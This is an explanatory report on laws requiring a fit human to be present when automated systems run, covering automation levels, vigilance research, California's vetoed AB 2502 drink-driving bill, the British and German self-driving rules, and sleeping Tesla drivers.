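# Legal requirements for a fit human to be present when AI operates

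## What these laws demand and what a human can add

A presence requirement is a legal rule that lets an automated system run only with a human on board, on watch or signing off its decisions. Legislators and regulators have written such rules for cars and trucks, airliners, medical software and decisions about welfare benefits. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of people who share decisions with algorithms, cites a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight or involvement. Such rules usually specify who the person must be, but they include much less detail about what the person must be able to do when the machine goes wrong.

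When a car in San Francisco steers, brakes and accelerates by itself with its owner behind the wheel, the owner still needs a driving licence and a blood alcohol level below 0.08 per cent. The car's design assumes that the owner is watching the road. By contrast, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs no licensed driver inside, though California requires it to have at least $5 million of liability cover, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a state-by-state table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a passenger in the back seat who never touches a control was driving, according to *AB 2502* (2026), an analysis of a drink-driving bill by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety.

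The two cars are at different levels on a scale that SAE International, a non-profit standards body, publishes and several legislatures have adopted. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation with no limits on where or when it can operate.

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the human supervises throughout, looking out for hazards and responding to them.
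- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The human must respond to a takeover request, a signal that the human must take control within a set time.
- At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures within its set conditions, and nobody expects the human to step in.

The owner's car is Level 2 and the taxi is Level 4. Level 3 is awkward for lawmakers because the human has no continuous task but must be fit to take over driving at short notice.

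### Five things a rule can demand

A legislature that wants a human around an automated system can ask for quite different things:

- **Presence.** Someone is in the seat, in the building or on the line.
- **Qualification.** That person holds a licence, certificate or training record, which shows past ability and leaves open their present condition.
- **Fitness.** The person can do the task at that moment: sober, awake, healthy, trained and attentive.
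- **Authority to intervene.** The brake pedal works, or the reviewer may refuse the machine's recommendation without asking anyone.
- **Time and information.** The person sees enough of the situation, early enough, to decide well.

Most statutes on automated vehicles require at most that a human be present and qualified. In July 2026 IIHS listed five states (Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont) that require a licensed driver in even the most automated cars. Arkansas requires one for the first six months of a company's operations and Kansas for the first twelve. Fitness requirements come mainly from drink-driving law, which applies to people who drive whether or not their car has any automation. Kansas drops its driver requirement if the vehicle lacks manual controls, evidently because a licensed person adds little without controls to use. That exemption is about authority,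 even though the rule as a whole is about licences.

Railway and nuclear law go further. US federal rail rules, which Crootof and colleagues hold up as a model, require the designers of certain automated train controls to give operators adequate warning before they need to act, and timely feedback on what the automation did and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. These duties fall on the designer, and the train driver isn't expected to make up for a missing warning by trying harder.

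Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system but, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out, does not require a human to be present. Article 26 obliges the organisation that uses the system to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. Those duties start to apply in December 2027.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list of four conditions, all necessary for oversight to work: the person must have the causal power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A seizure takes away self-control and may take away the other abilities too. Presence and qualification are not among the four. At best they help a person meet the conditions, so a rule that requires only those two does not ensure that the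 conditions are met. Most statutes have no counterpart to the condition about intentions, probably because an inspector can check a licence but not whether a reviewer cares about the job.

### What the person is for

Catching errors is the most obvious of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish for a human in an AI system. A human may correct the system, provide resilience when it breaks down, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the person affected, carry accountability, "stand in" as proof that somebody did something about the risk, add friction, fill a job (the "warm body" role), or act as an interface between the system and its users. Giving reasons and respecting dignity matter a great deal in criminal sentencing but hardly at all in steering a truck. Six purposes matter most for presence requirements, and what the person must do differs greatly among them.

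| Purpose of the rule | What it takes | Role in the scheme of Crootof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Fitness, information, time, authority | Corrective |
| Taking over when the system fails | Fitness, practised skill, working controls, time | Resilience |
| Deterring recklessness | A penalty the person knows about and might actually incur | No separate role |
| Giving the law someone to hold responsible | A name; to be fair, also authority, time and information | Accountability |
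| Protecting jobs | Presence | Warm body |
| Slowing deployment | Presence, at a cost | Friction |

A rule can fail at one of these and succeed at another. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an automated truck that needs an alert human at the wheel. If the human is there to correct errors, the rule works only if humans do better than the software in emergencies. If a union secured the rule to save jobs, it works as long as the driver has a job, even if the driver makes the truck less safe. Protecting work is a respectable aim. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom they cite, argues that meaningful jobs matter for self-worth and for how communities govern themselves. But Crootof and colleagues complain that professions tend to present job protection as error correction, and that legislators then never consider the obvious alternative of demanding better software and accepting the loss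 of jobs.

Human error correction can prevent many mistakes and still leave many in place. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, the error rate was 44 per cent. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not cleanly measure what review adds. Still, the figures suggest that review helped but was not enough.

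A rule can most easily be met on paper but fail in practice when its purpose is to make a human responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that the law may fairly blame a human who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But courts and employers can also blame a human who has none of these. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) named this outcome after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human in this position protects the system by taking the blame for it, despite having had little control over it.

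The destroyer USS John S. McCain, for example, collided with another vessel in 2017, and ten sailors died. It had helmsmen at the controls, but they lacked usable information about which station was steering. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without knowing it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that UK and EU law leave room for scapegoating when they do.

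Accountability is still a reasonable ground for requiring a human to be present. A named person with something to lose may refuse to start a trip or insist on repairs first. That benefit comes before the system runs and doesn't depend on the person reacting quickly later.

### Why watchers miss things

The first two purposes in the table require the person to notice that something is wrong. During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. Although they were trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "clock test", people watched a pointer move in regular steps on a simulated display and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National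 Academies chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. This fall in a watcher's detection of rare events is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments reproduced it with many kinds of task, and usually at least half of the loss came within fifteen minutes.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. A statute that requires drivers to remain alert is more like urging than like a break, though it also carries penalties, which Mackworth's instructions did not.

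The problem is worse when errors are rare, because people detect infrequent signals less accurately. Some of the classic experiments used about thirty signals an hour, whereas the owner of a good Level 2 car may wait weeks for an error that matters. Human supervision will therefore probably become less reliable as the automation improves, which is a weakness in a safety rule that relies on it.

Psychologists still dispute the cause. Watchers may become less sensitive to signals, grow reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking. The answer matters for enforcement because a camera can detect a driver who looks away from the road, but is unlikely to detect one who is looking straight ahead and has become slower to believe that a hazard is real.

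Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, built on findings like these to argue more broadly that automation undermines the work it leaves to people. Engineers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly monitors the process and takes over when something goes wrong. But nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over from a failing process requires more manual skill than usual, and that skill decays without practice. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing, and operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a sense of this. Finally, if the computer is there because it decides better than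 people do, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

"Impossible" is too strong as a general claim. A watcher whose accuracy falls by a tenth still catches a good deal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments with complex displays, of six to thirty-six signal sources, in which the decrement was small or absent over several hours, although people still missed signals. Driving may resemble watching those displays more than watching a clock hand. But the lack of time to respond is a bigger problem in cars than in the industrial plants Bainbridge mainly wrote about, where an operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening. Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not supply one and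 the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

She advised giving operators a period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, time on a simulator. She doubted that paperwork could make them pay attention. Managers often require operators to keep a log, she noted, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias is a separate problem, in which a person who is awake and watching accepts the machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have measured it experimentally in doctors, among others. Breaks and sobriety checks don't obviously help, because the person is already alert.

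### The odds of a rescue

A short calculation shows how these failures combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the automation in a supervised car makes a dangerous error, and a rescue needs four things in order, with each probability conditional on the steps before it. The driver is fit (0.95), notices the error (0.6), has time to respond (0.7) and acts correctly (0.9). The chance of a rescue is

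0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36.

If a flawless test kept every unfit driver off the road, the first number would become 1 and the chance of a rescue would rise to about 0.38. If drivers instead always noticed the problem, the chance would rise to 0.60, and if the only change were that they always had enough time, it would rise to 0.51. On these figures, a legislator who cared only about rescues would fund alarms and earlier warnings before breath tests.

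The result depends heavily on the 0.95. Suppose half the drivers who leave a nightlife district at two in the morning are unfit. The chance of a rescue is then 0.19, and screening out the unfit drivers doubles it to 0.38. These averages combine trips with very different chances, from roughly zero when the driver has passed out to 0.38 when the driver is fit.

Fitness also adds more when the later links are strong. If drivers noticed 95 per cent of errors and had time to respond to 95 per cent of those, perfect fitness would add about four percentage points instead of two. A regulator who improves alarms therefore has more reason to care about drivers' sobriety, and vice versa.

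The chain also leaves out the harm a supervisor can cause. A drunk supervisor may grab the wheel when the automation is working properly, or switch it off and drive. For some systems, this risk may be the better argument for a fitness rule, since it exists even where a rescue is very unlikely.

### When the requirement is a fiction

A legal fiction is something the law treats as true even though the people applying it know it is false or do not check. English courts once accepted the plea that Bordeaux was in London because it let them hear a dispute that otherwise belonged in France. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who began publishing essays on the subject in 1930, defined a fiction as a statement made with at least partial awareness that it is false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. Fictions are therefore neither lies nor mistakes, as Stern (2017) notes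 in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions*.

Fuller thought legal fictions could serve a legitimate purpose. In *Reviewing Legal Fictions*, Soifer says Fuller saw them as scaffolding, which lawyers use while they build and should then take down. Jeremy Bentham had been much harsher, comparing fictions in justice to swindling in trade. Soifer worries that fictions are not taken down, and that they channel how people think once accepted.

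The "do not check" part of the definition goes beyond Fuller and owes more to Smith (2007), who describes "new legal fictions" as false, debatable or untested factual premises on which judges base rules, often to serve another goal they do not state. Smith accepts that this goal may be a good one but still concludes that candour should usually take priority.

A law that requires a person to be present assumes that the person can help. This assumption can become false even if the law's wording never changes. The nineteenth-century jurist Henry Maine defined a legal fiction as an assumption that conceals a change in a rule whose wording stays the same. The rule "A licensed driver must be in the vehicle" can change in this way. It originally referred to a person who steered, but when a machine steers, it refers to a person who watches for hours with a licence that tested only steering.

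*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while appearing to preserve it. It proposes testing the reviewer's power directly by checking whether there is a minimum budget for review, whether the reviewer can reach the primary evidence, and whether anyone can measure the route to an override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) agrees that merely having overseers present may create an illusion of control, but warns that regulators will struggle to turn legal duties into criteria they can test.

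Two questions are enough to classify a rule: could the required person change the outcome, given how officials and companies apply the rule, and does anyone check that they can? If the person could not change the outcome, the requirement does not work as a safety measure, however well it protects jobs or assigns blame. If they could but nobody checks, the law relies on an untested assumption, which may be true. The owner of the supervised car in San Francisco can change the outcome on any trip when they are sober and looking at the road, because the wheel and pedals work. The taxi passenger could not, but California law does not rely on the passenger for anything.

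## Drink-driving law and cars that steer themselves

On 13 January 2018, California Highway Patrol officers found a Tesla stopped in the middle lane of the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, with a man slumped behind the wheel. They had to open the door because they could not wake him. His blood alcohol was more than twice the legal limit. He told them the car had been on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a Level 2 system, according to KTVU's *CHP*, a local television report. The officers arrested him and had the car towed. Tesla did not confirm that the system had been on, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

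In 2026, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin cited this arrest as a reason for AB 2502, a bill to write into California's Vehicle Code that a person who supervises a partly automated car is driving it. No legislator voted against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026, partly because a court had already convicted the Bay Bridge driver under existing law. Nobody in the debate defended the driver, but it was hard to define his offence in words that would still apply when software does more of the driving.

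### What counts as driving

In California it is a crime to "drive a vehicle" with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more. No statute defines "drive", so courts have supplied the meaning, most importantly the Supreme Court of California in *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991). A police officer had found Barrie Mercer slumped over the wheel of a car legally parked on a residential street, with his seat belt fastened, the lights on and the engine running. When the officer rocked the car and banged on it with a flashlight, Mercer woke and started pulling at the gear lever as if the car were already moving. He refused a chemical test and said, "I wasn't driving." The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked his licence for three years.

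The court sided with Mercer, holding that "drive", in ordinary use and in decades of case law, requires volitional movement, meaning that the person intentionally makes the vehicle move. California also let officers make a warrantless arrest for a misdemeanour only if it happened in their presence, with exceptions that did not cover a legally parked car. The officer never saw Mercer's car move, so the arrest for drink-driving was unlawful, and the revocation required a lawful arrest.

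Under the ruling, prosecutors can still prove movement from circumstances. In a 1985 case that the Supreme Court of California approved, the defendant was alone in the driver's seat of a car that stood on a freeway with its engine running, more than a mile from the on-ramp. The Bay Bridge case looks much the same, except that nobody in 1985 could suggest that the car had driven itself there. In 2007 the court held in *Troppman v. Valverde* that the law on consent to alcohol tests does not require proof that the person was driving just before the arrest, although the crime itself still requires driving.

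By the court's count in 1991, California was one of only seven states that punished simply "driving" while drunk. The other 43 punished "operating" a vehicle or being in "actual physical control" of it, either in addition to "driving" or in its place. Most of their courts had upheld findings against people asleep at the wheel of a stationary car with its engine on. Wisconsin's statute defined "drive" as exercising physical control over a vehicle's speed and direction while it was in motion, and "operate" as manipulating or activating any of the controls necessary to put it in motion.

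These verbs cover different conduct when software steers. A Level 2 supervisor with idle hands and feet may not be exercising physical control over speed and direction, and so might fall outside Wisconsin's definition of driving, but they have certainly activated the controls. Read literally, Wisconsin's "operate" might even cover a robotaxi passenger who presses a button to begin the ride. "Actual physical control" tends to depend on whether a person could readily set the car in motion, so it could apply to a drunk owner in the driver's seat of any car with working pedals, however good the software.

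Long before anyone could buy a car that steers itself, the California court noticed that a law using the broad verb "operate" may punish drivers who realise they are too drunk to continue and, as they should, pull over and sleep. The court left the choice of policy to the legislature. California's first drink-driving statute, in 1913, had covered anyone who would "operate or drive". The legislature dropped "operate" in 1923, and the court could find no explanation for the change.

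Courts can also interpret "drive" broadly. Colorado was among the seven "drive" states in 1991, but its courts had read the word as meaning actual physical control. The state's police now tell motorists that impairment laws apply when a vehicle is in automated mode. The Colorado State Patrol's *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible* reports 11 recorded crashes from 2021 to part of 2025 that involved automated vehicles and suspected impairment. The state does not consider the count complete, and "suspected" includes drivers who refused a test. The count shows that such crashes happen, but not at what rate.

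### Two drafts and a veto

Pellerin's February text defined "drive" to include the volitional movement of a vehicle at Level 0, 1, 2 or 3, as SAE defines those levels. An analysis for the Assembly's public safety committee raised two doubts. The first was that the bill might change little, because any volitional movement already counted as driving. The second was that a list ending at Level 3 might imply that nobody in a Level 4 or Level 5 car counts as driving it, even a drunk passenger who climbs into the front seat and starts steering.

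The Senate rewrote the text, and from July the bill referred to a vehicle whose engaged "driver support features" require a person to supervise it. It expressly included features that require constant supervision and those that require a person to take control on request. In August the Senate added an exclusion under which a person would not be driving if the features both required no supervision and would never prompt anyone to take control.

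About thirty organisations supported AB 2502, including police associations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the state's two big motoring clubs, and no organisation registered opposition. The Assembly passed the February version by 74 votes to 0 in April. The Senate passed the rewritten bill unanimously on 25 August, with either 38 or 40 ayes, depending on the legislative record. The Assembly accepted the changes by 79 votes to 0 the next day.

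In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim of keeping drunk drivers from using partial automation as an excuse. He objected that the bill left terms such as "driver support features" undefined, so police, prosecutors and courts might have to resolve "complex questions about a vehicle's software and capabilities" before deciding whether a drunk person was driving. That could make dangerous drivers harder to convict. He said the Bay Bridge conviction showed that existing law could work, and asked the legislature to return in 2027 with a framework covering more technologies and more traffic offences.

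The drafting objection seems right to me on the text, and it has a specific basis.

SAE's chart uses "driver support features" for Levels 0 to 2 and "automated driving features" for Levels 3 to 5. The enrolled bill used "driver support features" for all six levels. A defence lawyer for a Level 3 user could therefore have argued that the car had no "driver support feature" switched on, and the prosecutor would have had to reply that the legislature meant something different from the engineers. The February text avoided this problem by borrowing SAE's definitions, as the Vehicle Code already does when it defines an autonomous vehicle, though officers would still have had to find out which level was in use.

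Newsom's other point is weaker. One conviction of a Level 2 driver shows that the old law can apply to Level 2 drivers, but it is poor evidence about Level 3.

For Level 2 cars, the bill would mostly have publicized existing law. Pellerin blamed misleading advertising for persuading people that they could drink and let the car drive. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office argued, in a letter that the California Senate Committee on Public Safety reproduced, that the bill would make drivers aware of their responsibility. It might have, though few people read the Vehicle Code. Legislative staff could not tell whether the bill would send more people to jail, since the police probably enforce the existing law whatever the car's level of automation.

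### Four drunk people

The two drafts differ most clearly when applied to particular people. In the examples below, each person is well over the alcohol limit and has not touched the controls since the car set off.

| Person | Existing law | February text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 supervisor | Probably driving | Driving | Driving |
| Level 3 user | Probably driving, but arguable | Driving | Driving, despite the loose wording |
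| Owner alone in a private Level 4 car | Unclear | Unclear, because the list stops at Level 3 | Not driving, if the car never asks for a takeover |
| Robotaxi passenger | Very hard to prove | Not on the list | Not driving |

**The Level 2 supervisor** sits in the driver's seat, sets off and switches the system on. Committee staff thought that someone in that seat who intentionally acts to move the car, such as by steering or accelerating, would probably already count as driving it. Both drafts confirm this, the first by naming Level 2 and the second by referring to constant supervision.

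The Level 3 user has a better argument under existing law. California's standard jury instruction describes driving as intentionally causing a vehicle to move "by exercising actual physical control over it", and the software has that control for most of the trip. The argument may fail in practice because the user has usually driven by hand to reach the motorway, or wherever else the system works, and a prosecutor could rely on that part of the trip. Either draft would have made that unnecessary, and AB 2502 would have had its greatest legal effect on Level 3 users.

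The owner of the Level 4 car leaves a bar, gets in alone, chooses "home" and presses start. A prosecutor could call this volitional movement, since the owner intentionally caused the car to move. The defence would reply that the owner never had physical control, and that a person who tells a taxi driver where to go also intends movement. Under the February text, the defence could also argue from the omission of Level 4. The enrolled text settles the matter only for a car that never requests a takeover. But a Level 4 car could request one near the edge of its operating area, then park safely if nobody took over. Such a car *requests* a takeover without *requiring* one, so it fits neither the bill's inclusion nor its exclusion, and the old case law would still apply to the owner.

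**The robotaxi passenger** differs from the owner mainly because the passenger has no say over the car's maintenance or whether it is fit to go out. If the taxi breaks a traffic rule, police can deal with the company. But a passenger can still commit a drink-driving offence by interfering with the car. A California appeal court held in 2011 that a drunk front-seat passenger who grabbed the steering wheel and made the car move could be found to have driven it. The same reasoning should apply in a taxi with an empty driver's seat.

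### The British and German answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate legal status, the "user-in-charge", for someone who is in a position to control a vehicle but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light, but keeps other duties, including having insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. If the car issues a transition demand, Britain's term for a takeover request, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

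The immunity does not cover the user's own condition. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, recommended that a user-in-charge be qualified and fit to drive. British drink-driving law already applies to anyone driving or "in charge" of a vehicle. People who are only in charge have a defence if they can show there was no likelihood of their driving while over the limit. A drunk user-in-charge would struggle to show this, because the car might hand back control at any moment. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible and the people inside are passengers.

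Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024 but depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge until the authorities approve a car with a suitable feature.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has treated anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function, and uses it to control the vehicle, as the driver, even while the system steers. Drivers may turn away from the traffic but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive what is going on. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when they should recognise from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using it no longer hold. The second requirement is demanding because a driver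 who is allowed to look away must still notice, for example, that the road ahead is flooded.

German law therefore treats a drunk Level 3 user as a drunk driver, and the ordinary blood-alcohol limit of 0.05 per cent applies. Level 4 vehicles have separate rules. They have no driver while driving themselves, but a designated person must provide technical supervision from elsewhere.

Either approach would have dealt with California's Level 3 problem more cleanly than AB 2502. The German approach is easier to copy because it adds a sentence to an existing definition. The British one gives users more in return for staying sober, since they are no longer responsible for the software's mistakes.

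### What alcohol does to a takeover

Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption behind these rules in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*. They put 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator of a Level 3 car, with either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05 or 0.08 per cent. A simple task kept the drivers' attention off the road until they had to take over. At 0.08 per cent, they took significantly longer to re-engage and were worse at several aspects of controlling speed, distance and lane position. At 0.05 per cent, they did worse on fewer measures, and the differences were not statistically significant.

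The experiment found clear harm at California's limit but not at Germany's limit of 0.05 per cent. With only 36 people, it could easily have missed a small effect, so it does not show that 0.05 per cent is safe. Still, it suggests that legislators who apply the manual-driving limit to takeovers will not be badly wrong.

The volunteers were also a favourable group, so the results probably understate the problem among the drivers whom police find passed out. MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, a registry entry for the experiment, shows that they needed a driving licence, completed simulator training and were moderate drinkers, with no more than 14 drinks a week and a low score on a screening test for alcohol abuse. None was meant to get nearly as drunk as the man on the Bay Bridge, whose alcohol level was above 0.16 per cent.

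This evidence applies less directly to Level 2. A Level 3 user has to respond to an alarm, whereas a Level 2 supervisor has to notice an error that may come with no alarm. If alcohol slows people who have just been told to act, it seems likely to impair people at least as much when they must first notice that something is wrong. This is an inference, and an experiment with drunk Level 2 supervisors and failures that trigger no alarm would be a better basis for policy.

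*Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory was the main predictor of a successful takeover among sober drivers, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Alcohol impairs the first two, which may help explain how it affects takeovers. But the study also linked *better* inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse, to a higher risk of collision, and alcohol weakens inhibitory control too. These findings should not be added up to predict how a drunk driver would perform. They do show that sober people differ a good deal in how well they take over, and a blood alcohol limit cannot detect those differences.

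How much sobriety matters at Level 3 also depends on what the car does when the user doesn't respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), a simulator study of people who had been asleep, used a system that warned the driver for thirty seconds and then stopped the car. With that design, a drunk user who never responds ends up in a stationary car, which is much better than a crash at speed but still dangerous if the car stops in the middle lane of a bridge. A user who responds badly may be worse than one who doesn't respond, because control then passes from working software to a drunk driver.

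The value of sobriety differs among the four people above. A Level 2 car depends on its supervisor all the time, so sobriety matters on every trip. At Level 3, it matters at handovers and when the driver has to notice an obvious problem. In a true Level 4 car, requiring sobriety adds nothing to the driving and mainly keeps a drunk owner from interfering or switching to manual. For a robotaxi passenger, the requirement would add almost nothing, and it would stop robotaxis from taking drunk people home, which is one of their most useful functions.

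### A bright line or a safer ride home

The argument for requiring anyone in the driver's seat to be sober, whatever the software is doing, is mostly that such a rule is easier to enforce. After a crash, officers can measure alcohol with a breath or blood test without knowing which mode the car was in, whereas they have much less evidence of whether the driver was paying attention. Drinkers can also understand the rule before they go out. If the rule depended on the level of automation, people would have to make a technical judgment after drinking, when they are worst at it, about systems that many owners misunderstand when sober. The motoring clubs made a related argument for covering Level 3, where the user may have to take over "within seconds" and cannot do so safely when drunk.

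The argument against barring drunk owners from using the automation is that some of them will travel anyway. They may drive by hand, which is also illegal, with no software to help them or to blame. Whether allowing them to use the automation would reduce harm depends on what they would otherwise have done.

Suppose that a trip with a sober human driver carries a risk of 1, and that a drunk person driving by hand carries a risk of 10. The second number is invented but not absurd: a study in Virginia Beach that the US road safety regulator published in 2015 put the crash risk at about four times normal at 0.08 per cent and twelve times at 0.15. Suppose also that a share *s* of the drunk people who would use the automation would otherwise have driven by hand, and that the rest would have taken a taxi at a risk of 1. Without permission, the average risk is

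10*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 9*s*.

If a Level 2 car with a drunk supervisor has a risk of 6, permitting this reduces harm only when 1 + 9*s* is greater than 6, where *s* is the share of users who would otherwise have driven drunk. That share would have to be more than 56 per cent. If a Level 4 car has a risk of 0.5, permitting drunk people to use it reduces harm even when *s* is zero.

The 6 may well be too generous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes even with ordinary drivers, and a drunk supervisor is a poor safeguard against the errors that remain. Permission would also tempt people who now take taxis to use their own cars, which lowers *s*. For Level 2, the bright line looks clearly right. Level 3 is a closer case, but the bright line looks right there too, because the drunk person would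 have to drive to and from the motorway.

The argument reverses for Level 4 cars. Waymo, which runs robotaxis without drivers, has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If a private car could match that, a law barring its drunk owner from riding in it would be hard to defend on safety grounds. The court in *Mercer* saw value in letting drunk drivers park and wait, and a car that takes them home without their help serves the same purpose better.

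A drunk owner might still take the wheel, so the rule could depend on where the owner sits. California's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever engages the technology. A drink-driving law could use only the first half of that definition for Level 4 cars, so that a drunk owner may ride in the back but not sit at working controls. An officer can see where someone is sitting without asking about software. Leaving the driver's seat of a Level 2 car to sit in the back is far more dangerous than anything the man on the Bay Bridge did, so the rule would still need a way to tell the two kinds of car apart. A visible mark on the vehicle or its registration record would be enough.

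## Checking that a driver is awake and sober

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones into a closed stretch of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked Highway Patrol car. Two officers standing behind it ran clear, but two sitting inside were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital. The driver told officers that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most capable Level 2 system.

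KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that dashcam video shows the collision and that investigators said the driver was not drunk. He would therefore have passed a breath test. The evidence that he was asleep and that the software was driving comes mostly from his own account. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two* (2026) points out that news outlets disagreed about the software. CBS Sacramento first reported that police had not determined whether it was on, and later that investigators described it as on. NBC Bay Area reported that its status was unknown. A police spokesman said the brakes seemed to have come on one or two seconds before impact, which could mean that the driver woke up or that the car braked by itself. Prosecutors had filed no charges by 16 October.

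People have little reason to falsely claim they fell asleep at the wheel. The claim about the software deserves more doubt, because it shifts some of the blame to Tesla. Early police statements can also be wrong. In 2021 the Highway Patrol said that Autopilot had been on in a fatal crash near Fontana, then said a day later that this was unconfirmed, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

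The car's records may settle the question, but no US federal rule requires a car to record whether a Level 2 system was on. After two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024, investigators needed Ford's help to find this out, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot write rules.

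### Reports of sleeping drivers

A few weeks before the Fairfield crash, officers in the same part of California noticed a Tesla travelling at 60 mph with its driver slumped forward in dark sunglasses. They stopped the car, found that the driver had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, and fined the driver for unsafe speed, according to *테슬라 자율주행 믿고 '꿀잠' 잔 美 운전자에 벌금* (서, 2026), a Korean article that draws on the New York Post. Sixty is an ordinary motorway speed, so the officers presumably considered it unsafe because the driver was asleep.

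The evidence is weaker in a case from British Columbia in July. A motorist filmed a woman slumped at the wheel of a Tesla travelling at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway, and said two children were in the back. Carscoops' *A Tesla Driver Appears To Nap At 62 MPH With Two Kids* assumed the car had Full Self-Driving and suggested the woman's sunglasses had defeated its camera. Nobody had confirmed either point, and Carscoops could not explain how she got past the sensor in the steering wheel.

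Police in Ottawa fined another sleeping Tesla driver C$490 in November. In the United States, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to act against Tesla, citing a news report that had collected 43 videos of sleeping drivers (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*). Police often arrive too late. California officers could not find a driver whom a witness had filmed near Colton in March, and Colorado troopers could not find a Tesla whose driver and passenger both reportedly appeared to be asleep. In Cowboy State Daily's *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (2026), a full-time Uber driver from Wyoming also admitted dozing off with the system on during long drives home.

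These reports show that people can sleep in a supervised car at motorway speed, but not how often it happens, because drivers whom an alarm wakes within seconds don't get filmed. Monitoring has also reportedly worked at least once. OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a Cybertruck owner who lost consciousness on a freeway. Tesla's software reportedly detected this, slowed down, switched on the hazard lights and pulled over.

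### What the sensors measure

Driver monitoring began with the steering wheel, where a torque sensor measures the small twisting force that a hand applies. The car warns the driver if the sensor detects no force for some time. But a sleeping person's hand or a weight strapped to the rim can supply that force. Some cars instead have a touch-sensitive rim, which detects contact but cannot show whether the person is awake.

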